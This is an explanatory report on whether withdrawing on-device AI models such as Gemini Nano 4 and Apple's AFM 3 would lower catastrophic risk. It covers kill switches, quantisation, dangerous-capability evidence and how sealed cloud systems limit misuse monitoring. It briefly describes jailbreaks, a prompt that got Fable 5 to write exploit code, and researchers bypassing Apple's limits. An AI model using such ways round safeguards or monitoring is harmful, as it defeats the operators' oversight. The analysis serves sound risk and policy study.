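# Whether being able to withdraw on-device AI models matters for catastrophic risk

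## What does it mean to withdraw an AI model from people's devices?

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own phone, laptop or browser instead of in a company's data centre. Most are language models, which take in text, and in some cases images or sound, and produce text. Google's Chrome browser can download a small one, Gemini Nano, and Apple builds its own into its operating systems. These models summarise articles, proofread messages, take dictation and help to detect scams. Because they run on the device, they can work without a network connection.

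Withdrawing an on-device AI model means ceasing to distribute it and disabling or deleting the copies that people already have. Companies might do this because a model works badly or breaks a law, but the question here is only whether being able to do it would lower the chance of a catastrophe. The question is topical because members of the US Congress have proposed several AI "kill switches" since July 2026, beginning with the AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu announced in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point objected that AI also sits on phones and laptops, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

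### Weights, and why a model fits on a phone

A language model is physically a large file of numbers, called parameters, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines parameters as the numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Weights are, strictly, the parameters that set the strength of the connections inside the model, but they make up nearly all parameters, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. Anyone who has a usable copy of the weights can run the model without help from the company that trained it.

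The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the space that each one takes. Developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. Take a model with 3 billion parameters, the size of the smaller of Apple's two current on-device models. At 16 bits each, the weights fill 48 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. A phone with 8 gigabytes of working memory, which the operating system and every open app must share, could hardly spare that much. At 4 bits each, the same weights fill 12 billion bits, or 1.5 gigabytes, and the model fits. (Apple does compress its models, but the 4 bits here are only an illustration.)

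Quantisation stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a smaller set of values. A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values, while a 4-bit parameter can take only 16. Going from 16 bits to 4 should cut memory use to a quarter, and the savings on real models are close to that. Google estimates that the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, its family of freely downloadable models, needs 26.7 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits and 6.7 gigabytes at 4 bits. Conversation takes additional memory.

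Rounding reduces a model's quality somewhat. To limit the loss, developers can imitate the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate for it. *Gemma 4 QAT models* reports that Google used this method and a format designed for phones to shrink the smallest Gemma 4 model to about 1 gigabyte.

Some models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each request or word fragment. One Gemma 4 model has 26 billion parameters and activates 4 billion for each fragment of text. This makes it faster to run, but all 26 billion must still be held in memory. A low count of active parameters is therefore not enough to show that a model will fit on a phone.

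### Open weights and agents

An open-weight model, such as Gemma 4, is one whose weights anyone may download and keep. The term describes who may hold the model, whereas "on-device" describes where it runs, and a model is often one without being the other. The largest open-weight models need a rack of specialised chips, so they can't run on people's own devices. Gemini Nano runs on an ordinary laptop, but Chrome downloads, updates and sometimes removes the file.

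The difference matters for withdrawal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a company can open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release. After release, the company can no longer control who has access, monitor what they do or roll the model back. A fix reaches users only if they choose to install it. A company that manages an on-device model through its own browser or operating system gives up less control, though more than a company that keeps the weights on its servers.

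An agent is a model plus software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human oversight. For example, an agent can open an airline's website and book a flight, while a chatbot only explains how to do it. The software, which engineers often call a harness, passes the model's output to tools such as a browser or a command line, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, said in the Arizona Daily Star that a harness can be just 20 to 30 lines of code. Disabling a model does not necessarily stop an agent because, according to Nguyen, a harness that loses its connection to one company's model can switch to another's.

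### Switching off a server and withdrawing from devices

When a model runs only in a data centre, the company holds every running copy. Users send requests and receive answers over the network, but never have the weights. The company can therefore restrict or stop the model in several ways, and if those fail, someone can cut the power. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the responses that the bill would require large developers to keep available: refusing new requests, blocking particular accounts, cutting the model's computing power, disabling a single ability, or shutting the model down entirely.

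Shutting off the data centre that runs a model doesn't require customers to cooperate or have their machines online. But Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND noted in the Arizona Daily Star that it stops everyone else's work there too, so a company may hesitate. A shutdown also doesn't disable stolen copies of the weights.

On devices, "withdrawal" can mean any of three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

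The mildest form of withdrawal is to stop new downloads. The company removes the file from its distribution servers, so devices that lack the model never receive it. Devices that already have it keep running it as before.

A stronger measure is to disable the model with an update that makes the browser or operating system stop using it or switch to a different one. This works on devices that connect and accept the update. It does not necessarily delete the file, and a person who has copied the weights and found other software that can read them can still use the model.

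The strongest measure is deletion, in which the managing software erases the weights from the device. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome already deletes Gemini Nano when free disk space runs low, when an employer's policy turns the feature off, or when the user has failed other eligibility criteria for 30 days. It can do so mid-session, even while requests are in progress. The listed triggers don't include a safety recall, although the same mechanism could presumably be used for one. Some users can also remove the model themselves through a setting that, as Android Authority reported, prevents it from downloading again. In each case Chrome erases only its own copy, so duplicates in other folders or on other machines survive.

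When a company says it has "withdrawn" a model, it may mean that it has erased nearly every copy, or only that new users can no longer get one.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Here, catastrophic risk means the chance of mass deaths, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control over AI. The most useful source for numerical thresholds is a Californian law of September 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53. A single incident meets the law's threshold if it either kills or seriously hurts over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation.

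The incident must also take one of three forms. In the first, the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, the model acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, the model evades the control of its developer or user.

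The statute excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also applies only to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That amount is typical of the largest projects and far more than is used to train a small phone model. The thresholds are still worth applying to on-device models, although the law does not cover them.

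Ordinary harms, including some serious ones, fall below this threshold. A phone that summarises a message wrongly may embarrass its owner or make her miss an appointment. A fraudster may use a model to write more convincing letters. Bengio and colleagues count scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the well-documented harms, though systematic data on how common they are remain scarce. Many small frauds could add up to more than $1 billion, but they would not be a single incident, and the remedies (bank controls, policing, better filters) differ from those for an attack on a power grid. A company may have excellent reasons to withdraw a model that produces bad summaries, but those reasons have little bearing on catastrophic risk.

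### Two views of whether withdrawal matters

One view is that on-device models are too weak for their withdrawal to matter. A model that must share a phone's memory with other software is good for short, bounded tasks. The abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as expert guidance on a pathogen or a long and adaptive intrusion into a network, require far larger models, which run on servers that their owners can switch off. Apple, for example, assigns agentic tool use and complex reasoning to its most capable server model. Tse and colleagues observe that even large models with open weights take substantial computing power and skill to serve and modify, which concentrates the danger among well-resourced actors. On this view, deleting a summariser from millions of laptops would not prevent a disaster, and users would lose the scam detection that came with it.

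The opposing view is that capable agents will run on ordinary hardware within years, and that the means of withdrawing them must exist beforehand. Quantisation shrinks models, consumer chips are improving, and distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, passes on some of the larger model's ability. Google's *Gemma 4* already advertises the model as a basis for autonomous agents, describes its smallest versions as running completely offline on phones, and invites Android developers to prototype agentic features. This is a vendor's account of what people might build, and it doesn't measure how well such agents work or how dangerous they could be. Still, if the trend continues, fewer and fewer dangerous systems will depend on a server that someone can switch off. A company also cannot easily add a means of withdrawing a model to devices that have stopped taking its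 updates.

The California legislature accommodated both positions in SB 53. It aimed the law at the most advanced systems and wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. It also found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

These views are more compatible than they seem, because one describes the present and the other is a forecast. People who accept both might disagree only about when the forecast will come true. It is harder to agree on what would happen then. Capable local agents might make a company's power to withdraw its models more valuable. They might also make it nearly useless, because equally capable open-weight models would run on the same machines.

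### Four conditions

Withdrawing a model averts a catastrophe only if four conditions all hold. The list is this report's own way of organizing the question, not an established test.

1. The model can contribute to a catastrophe. It must make a material difference to a weapon, an attack or a loss of control, either alone or as part of an agent. A model that repeats what any library holds fails this condition.

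2. Withdrawal reaches the copies that matter. These need not be the majority. If the danger comes from one attacker, erasing the model from every device except his achieves nothing. If it comes from a fault that shows itself on millions of ordinary phones at once, reaching most of them could help a great deal.

3. No equal substitute is at hand. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the amount by which a model's release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Withdrawal can remove only that margin. If a user who loses Gemini Nano can download a similar Gemma model the same afternoon, the margin is small.

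4. Withdrawal comes in time. Someone has to notice the danger, decide to act and get the instruction to the devices before the harm is done. Noticing is harder when a model runs offline, where the company does not see the requests as it would on its own servers. Deciding is hard too: Vermeer's point about kill switches in general is that their operator needs to be quick and also fairly sure.

Because all four conditions must hold, moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose a local model is about to contribute to a catastrophe, so the capability condition is met. If there is an even chance that withdrawal reaches the right copies, an even chance (given that) that no substitute exists, and an even chance (given both) that withdrawal comes in time, then withdrawal averts the catastrophe one time in eight. These figures are invented, but with any figures, the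 product will be near zero if one factor is.

The conditions are also in tension. Progress that makes small models more capable strengthens the case that they could do great harm. But it also tends to produce more models of similar ability from more developers, so removing any one of them is less likely to leave an attacker without a replacement.

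## Could today's on-device models contribute to a catastrophe?

The models that Apple and Google now put on phones very probably can't contribute to a catastrophe. The evidence is thin, though, because neither company appears to have published tests of these models for dangerous abilities. There is a serious case that somewhat larger models, which run on a good laptop or desktop, can already do real harm.

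### What Apple and Google have shipped

Apple describes two current on-device models, AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced (AFM stands for Apple Foundation Models). AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, keeping the rest in the device's flash storage until they are needed. Apple previewed both models in the summer of 2026 and released iOS 27, the iPhone software built around them, on 14 September.

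Few phones can run the larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced. According to Tom's Guide's *Your phone may run iOS 27, but only these devices run everything*, 15 iPhone models have the 8 gigabytes of memory that Apple's AI features require, but only six have the 12 gigabytes that this model requires. Recent iPads and Macs can run it too. So far Apple uses it for two Siri features, more expressive voices and better dictation. In Apple's published speech and dictation results, the model ran at its smallest setting, with 1 billion active parameters.

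Google's newest phone model, Gemini Nano 4, reached the public in August. *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026) lists the first seven devices, which are the four Google Pixel 11 phones and three Samsung folding phones. Google said in April that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices, so that figure counted earlier, weaker versions.

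Gemini Nano 4 comes in two sizes. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, Google built the "Fast" version from Gemma 4 E2B and the "Full" version from Gemma 4 E4B, the two smallest of its open-weight models. The "E" stands for "effective". E2B has 5.1 billion parameters, but more than half are in look-up tables, and most of the calculation uses only 2.3 billion. For E4B, the figures are 8 billion in total and 4.5 billion effective.

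Google suggested modest tasks to app developers: checking a comment against a forum's rules, dividing a savings goal by 26 paychecks, or working out when to send a reminder. For Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026), Robert Triggs tried a preview of both versions on a Pixel 10 Pro XL. Both did simple arithmetic and summarised a short text competently, but wrongly told him that "strawberry" contains two r's. That mistake is weak evidence about dangerous abilities, since language models read text in fragments and often make mistakes with single letters. Triggs judged more generally that models this small will never match the accuracy and abilities of the far larger ones in data centres.

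### How the scores compare with the frontier

Apple has published little that would allow a comparison with other developers' models. Its human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers on 45.6 percent of text prompts and those of its 2025 predecessor on 23.3 percent, which shows only that the model has improved on its predecessor. Apple promised benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer", but as of early October its latest report appears to be *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), which covers the previous generation and compares it with open models of similar size.

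Google has published more. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for E2B and E4B, which are the closest evidence on Gemini Nano 4. The table compares them with the scores of Gemma 4 31B, the largest model in the family, which needs about 19 gigabytes of memory even after quantisation. All scores are percentages.

| Test | What the model must do | E2B | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
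| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 43.4 | 58.6 | 84.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve programming problems | 44.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | Complete long jobs on a command line | 3.0 | 8.0 | 36.0 |
| Tau2, telecom | Resolve a customer's problem using software tools | 19.7 | 18.4 | 69.3 |
| MRCR v2, 128k | Retrieve the right one of eight similar items from a very long text | 19.1 | 25.4 | 66.4 |

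GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25 percent. E2B scores higher, but not by enough for anyone to rely on its advice in a laboratory. Both phone-sized models do worst on the tests that require many steps or a long memory.

Frontier models score higher still. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a server model released in November 2025, scored 91.9 percent on GPQA Diamond and 77.0 percent on the long-text test. Developers have released stronger server models since, so the gap is probably wider now.

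The gap looks much smaller on Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 there, and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 1508. A 57-point difference means that people would prefer the leader's answer only about 58 percent of the time. But Arena mostly measures whether an answer pleases its reader, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate a good model from an excellent one. Google reports no Arena rating for E2B or E4B.

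The scores may also overstate what the phones can do. Google tested the Gemma models in "thinking mode", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The preview of Gemini Nano 4 that Triggs used did not yet have that mode.

### Missing tests of dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, or how well it could do these things by itself. These tests are expensive, and developers run them mainly on frontier models.

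Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 reports tests for five kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. With safety filters switched off, models of every size produced few violations of Google's policies. These tests measure how often a model produces forbidden content when people ask for it, but not how much dangerous information it could provide if someone retrained it to comply, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. Google DeepMind also says that Gemma 4 underwent the same safety evaluations as Google's proprietary Gemini models, but the card's evaluation results include no scores for biological, chemical or cyber abilities.

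Apple describes similar work on AFM 3. It trained the models to respect a list of sensitive topics, added separate guardrail models for different languages, and had people try to provoke harmful answers. It reports no results on weapons or hacking.

Without such tests, outsiders must infer these models' limits from general scores. The lack of testing doesn't imply that the models are dangerous, since a company might reasonably skip a costly test if it is sure its model lacks the capability being tested.

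Developers have reported much more worrying abilities in server models. OpenAI sorts its models by risk under its Preparedness Framework, whose top two levels are High and Critical. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) says that model was the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

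The biological risk is less clear-cut. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. All these assessments come from the developers themselves and concern models that run in data centres.

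### Why size limits what a model can do

A model's knowledge has to fit in its parameters. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2024) found that the models it tested stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the training text contained, and then measured how much of it the models could reproduce.

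At that rate, AFM 3 Core's 3 billion parameters could hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. AFM 3 Core Advanced could hold 40 billion bits, or 5 gigabytes, although it can use only part of this for each request. Kimi K2.6, one of the largest open-weight models, has a trillion parameters and could hold 250 gigabytes, more than 300 times as much as AFM 3 Core.

Still, 750 megabytes can hold a lot of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which would exceed the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A 3-billion-parameter model could hold nearly half as much, so its limited capacity doesn't rule out its containing a dangerous recipe.

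The stronger argument is that a small model retains rare facts less well. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit. Common facts appear constantly in web training data, while the practical know-how for producing a pathogen may appear a handful of times or never. A phone model must also use its capacity for grammar, code and dozens of languages. Compression may reduce that capacity further. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their trained models' parameters to 4 bits, capacity dropped to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Apple and Google simulate this rounding during training, which probably reduces the loss.

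A model that can search the web needs to remember less. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, Google found that search raised the score of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model from 8.7 to 17.2 percent. Google does not report this comparison for E2B or E4B. Search helps a would-be attacker less when the crucial details are not online. The model must also still know what to look for and recognise a wrong answer.

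Long tasks pose a different problem because errors accumulate, so a small difference in reliability per step becomes a large difference in what an agent can finish. Suppose an agent completes each step correctly 95 percent of the time and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It will finish a 20-step task 36 percent of the time and a 50-step task 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will finish them 82 and 61 percent of the time. This calculation underestimates real agents, which can notice some mistakes and try again, but weaker models are bad at noticing mistakes. E4B scored 8 percent on Terminal Bench Hard, compared with 36 percent for the larger model in its family, which is consistent with this.

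The third limit is context, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. E2B and E4B accept up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel, but the long-text scores in the table show that they usually fail to retrieve the right item from a text that long. An intruder exploring a company's network has to keep track of many machines, passwords and failed attempts, and an agent that loses track of these will repeat itself or give up.

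### Puri's case that small models are dangerous

The most detailed argument on the other side is in *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026). Prateek Puri, a researcher at RAND, argues that governments have focused on models that need a great deal of computing power and neglected "low-compute" models, which he defines as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. This includes every model that runs on phones, but also models that need a powerful laptop or a desktop.

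Puri first measured how fast the model size needed to reach a given score was shrinking. He downloaded results for more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. At each date, he took the models that beat a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below, to avoid relying on a single exceptional model. For an average score of 35 percent, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

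This is good evidence that small models have improved at tests, but weaker evidence that they have become dangerous. None of the six tests measures an ability to cause harm, and a score of 35 percent was not especially high even on that leaderboard, where the best model reached 52 percent. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. The paper is dated January 2026, but its data seem older, since many of its web references have access dates of May 2025.

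The second part of the study asks how much computing power an attacker would need. Puri chose four past or typical campaigns of abuse and estimated the work that AI models would have to do to reproduce them:

- A fraud against the network-equipment company Ubiquiti, which lost over $46 million in 2015 after criminals impersonated its employees by email. Puri assumed about 1,000 targets and ten emails to each over two weeks.
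- Sexual extortion with fake nude images, based on the DeepNude program of 2019. He assumed about 100,000 images.
- Voice-cloning fraud, in which software must transcribe what a victim says, compose a reply and speak it in a stolen voice within a second or two.
- A network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages on Brexit in two weeks.

Puri measured how much calculation and memory traffic several small models needed to produce a piece of text, an image or a stretch of speech, then scaled up those measurements to estimate the totals for whole campaigns. He did not run any of the campaigns or test them on volunteers. Because email length or model size could vary, he ran many simulations with different values, then widened the resulting range by a factor of ten in each direction.

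He compared the results with Nvidia's V100, an older data-centre chip, and the M2 Ultra, which Apple puts in expensive desktop computers. For every campaign, a large part of the estimated range was within the capacity of either chip alone. Ten V100s, which he says would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand, would exceed even the upper estimates.

The writing campaigns need little hardware. Triggs measured Gemini Nano 4 Fast producing an average of 19 word fragments a second on a phone. Puri allowed up to 500 fragments for each fraudulent email. At that speed, one phone could write all 10,000 emails in about three days. It could write the 65,000 Twitter posts, at 100 fragments each, in about four days. This estimate ignores heat, battery life and the time needed to read replies, but it supports Puri's claim that computing power is not the obstacle.

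Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models of this size can carry out the campaigns successfully. In the one directly relevant experiment he cites, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. His evidence for phishing is less direct. Researchers found that Claude 3.5, a server model, wrote deceptive emails as effectively as human experts, and Puri points out that several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Arena. A higher Arena rating doesn't guarantee better phishing, but better phishing is plausible because fraud avoids the three limits that make small models poor at harder tasks. A fraudulent email is short, requires no rare knowledge and only has to fool a few recipients.

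In the Ubiquiti simulation, Puri assumed that the criminals already controlled the company email accounts they needed. Breaking into those accounts may be the harder part of the crime.

### Biological weapons and hacking

Puri also writes that someone using AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little computing power. That may be true, but he didn't simulate such an attack, and he notes elsewhere that making a virus requires a laboratory as well as a design.

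OpenAI tested the more dangerous possibilities directly before it released its open-weight gpt-oss language models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues examined how harmful a skilled attacker could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by retraining it. That model has about 117 billion parameters, nearly 40 times as many as AFM 3 Core.

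The researchers retrained gpt-oss themselves. For biology, they rewarded the model for solving tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as an agent on "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. In both areas, the retrained model did worse than o3, a server model that OpenAI offered to the public at the time and rated below its High threshold. In biology, gpt-oss added at most a little to what other open-weight models could already do.

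OpenAI's August 2025 study is the best evidence that phone-sized models fall short of the threshold, because it measured what an attacker's best effort could get from a model, not how often the model refused. The 117-billion-parameter model it tested stayed below the threshold after hostile retraining, so a 3-billion-parameter model from the same period would almost certainly have done so too. However, OpenAI was judging its own product by its own standard, just before releasing it. The result is also too old to establish what the best small models of late 2026 could do after the same retraining.

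Small models have come closest to frontier results in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its server model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE then gave code containing some of those flaws to smaller and cheaper models, and described the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. All eight models he tried, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters, recognised a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers use.

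The main objection is that Fort gave the models a short passage of code that he already knew was faulty, whereas Mythos had to find the flaw in a very large program. Fort acknowledged this but argued that ordinary software can do much of the work of selecting passages for a model to examine.

His reply has some force, since a small model takes so little computing power that it can be run on every function in a program, but the difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and the model wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. Someone must then sort through about 5,000 false alarms to find the ten real flaws. After that, the attacker must write code that exploits a flaw, get into a particular target and stay there undetected. E2B and E4B do worst at long tasks like these.

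The model with 3.6 billion active parameters was not a phone model either. It appears to have been gpt-oss-20b, which has 21 billion parameters in total and needs about 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Which of these harms would be catastrophic

None of Puri's four campaigns comes near SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Ubiquiti's loss of $46 million was severe for the company, but an incident would have to cause more than 20 times that much damage to qualify. The FBI put 2023 losses from business email fraud at $2.9 billion, and small models could well increase that total, but it comes from many separate crimes. Sexual extortion can devastate its victims, but it also consists of separate crimes against individuals.

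The disinformation campaign is harder to classify, but it falls outside the definition used here because even a successful one would not by itself cause mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Changing a country's government or treaties by deception would still be grave. Puri describes the Brexit accounts as thought to have influenced the referendum, but we can't infer from the number of posts how many votes they changed.

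A biological attack could kill enough people to count as a catastrophe many times over, but small models look weakest here because such an attack depends on rare knowledge and practical skill. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals or a power grid could also count as a catastrophe, and a small model might already help with one part of it, such as recognising a flaw in code. But an attacker capable of doing the rest would probably use a better model.

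The models in the most worrying results are also not the ones that Apple and Google manage. Puri's definition extends to 30 billion parameters, Fort's smallest model needs a well-equipped laptop, and OpenAI studied a model that needs a data-centre chip or an unusually large desktop. All of these models have open weights. Apple could remove AFM 3 Core from every iPhone, and Google could remove Gemini Nano 4 from every Pixel, but this would not delete any copies of the open-weight models.

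## Does sending hard tasks to the cloud keep dangerous abilities under the company's control?

For now it mostly does, because Apple and Google run their more capable models in data centres, where the companies can switch them off. But a company will only stop a model in time if it notices that something is wrong, and both companies have built some servers so that their staff cannot see what users ask. They also do not divide tasks between phone and server according to how dangerous the tasks are.

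### One request, step by step

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for running larger models on servers whose contents Apple itself cannot read. Apple introduced the design in a 2024 document, *Private Cloud Compute*, which explains most of the steps it follows. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the software on Apple's devices to examine how they carry out those steps. Suppose someone asks her phone to summarise a long email.

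1. The phone's software chooses between the on-device model and the server. Dittmar and colleagues found that a background program makes this choice without telling the user, and that no setting restricts Apple's AI features to local models. In their tests, a Mac proofread and rewrote text by itself but sent it to the server for a summary.

2. The phone shows that it is entitled to use the service. An Apple identity server gives each eligible device a reusable credential, which the phone exchanges for a batch of tokens to spend on requests. Apple signs these without seeing their serial numbers, so it can later recognise its own signature but can't tell which device it signed for.

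3. The phone checks the servers' software. Apple enters a digital fingerprint of every release in a public log, from which it cannot remove an entry without detection. Each server sends a certified statement of the software it is running. If the fingerprint is not in the log, the phone does not send the request.

4. The phone encrypts the request so that only a few of the servers it has checked can decrypt it, then sends it through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the phone's internet address but not the request, while the server sees the request but not the address.

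5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so its engineers have no ordinary way to look inside, even during an outage. Every restart also destroys the keys to anything the server wrote to its disk.

All of this originally ran on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud, where it runs AFM 3 Cloud Pro, its model for agentic tasks and complex reasoning. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of the software, and its devices will trust only releases it has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, and InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside Google's. Presumably, then, either company can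 stop AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple by withdrawing the software and Google by cutting power to the machines.

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for phone features such as Magic Cue, which offers suggestions without waiting for a request. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), phones again use anonymous tokens, a third-party relay and an encrypted connection to a server they have checked, and the system discards the data when the session ends. For the first release, Google published fingerprints of its server software but not the software itself, whereas Apple publishes both. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* notes that many of its newer phone features instead run on the same infrastructure as its other products.

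Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data if it chose to. The reviewers consider this unavoidable, because a chip must see the data it works on and whoever designs the chip could add a way to copy the data out. The same reasoning applies to Apple. When these companies say they "cannot" read requests, they mean that they have given up the normal means of doing so and would have to rebuild part of the system to regain them.

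### Stopping, limiting and watching

A company that runs an ordinary chatbot on its own servers can stop the model, limit what people do with it, and watch for misuse. A sealed system such as Private Cloud Compute preserves some of these powers much better than others.

Apple can still stop the model, because doing so doesn't require reading users' requests. It could turn off the servers, refuse to issue tokens, or update its devices so that they no longer make requests.

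Apple and Google can still partly limit how their models are used. Apple already restricts how many tokens it issues to a device, and both companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They can also put automatic filters inside the sealed system, so that no employee has to see the answers. Anderson and colleagues describe how Google does this, with servers that check each answer against its policies before it goes back to the phone.

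Singling out an abuser is harder because Apple doesn't know who sent which requests. But Dittmar and colleagues explain that each encrypted request carries the device's reusable credential as well as a token, and that Apple could use this credential to act against abuse. Apple says it doesn't currently do so.

Limits that depend on the user's device are weaker than limits on the server. Apple reserves direct access to Private Cloud Compute for its own software, and when Dittmar and colleagues studied it, most features that used it did a single job, such as summarising. They switched off some of a Mac's security protections and sent the server their own questions, which in effect gave them a general chatbot. They still needed valid tokens, so Apple could have capped or refused their requests. They used an earlier model than AFM 3, and Apple may have blocked this method since.

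A company that runs a sealed system mostly loses the ability to watch for misuse. A single request to find a bug in a piece of code is usually innocent, but five hundred such requests about one hospital's software, followed by questions about hiding from its security staff, are not. An operator that keeps records can see the pattern, trace the account and look for others like it. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it, and Apple has no ordinary way to link one request to the next.

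Apple still allows certain predefined and audited measurements to leave its servers, and Google can collect anonymous statistics. If the companies chose to count refusals, they could notice a sudden rise in dangerous requests, though they would not learn who sent them or which ones the model had answered. Outsiders can also report misuse, but victims can do so only after they have been harmed.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for its Fable 5 model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study and counter jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and acknowledges that this requirement hurt it with customers.

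Apple's choice seems reasonable for a model that summarises email. It would be much riskier for a model that could plan and carry out an intrusion, and the companies are moving towards such models. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) announced that Google's sealed system would give phone features access to its most capable Gemini models. An attacker can't easily use Magic Cue to help with an intrusion, because the feature is so narrow. AFM 3 Cloud Pro is meant for agents, which can't be restricted as tightly, so Apple will have to rely more on filters that work without human supervision.

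### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two server models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all their users at once. It had released both on 9 June, and they used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

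At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order forbidding access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the administration feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards this way.

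The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

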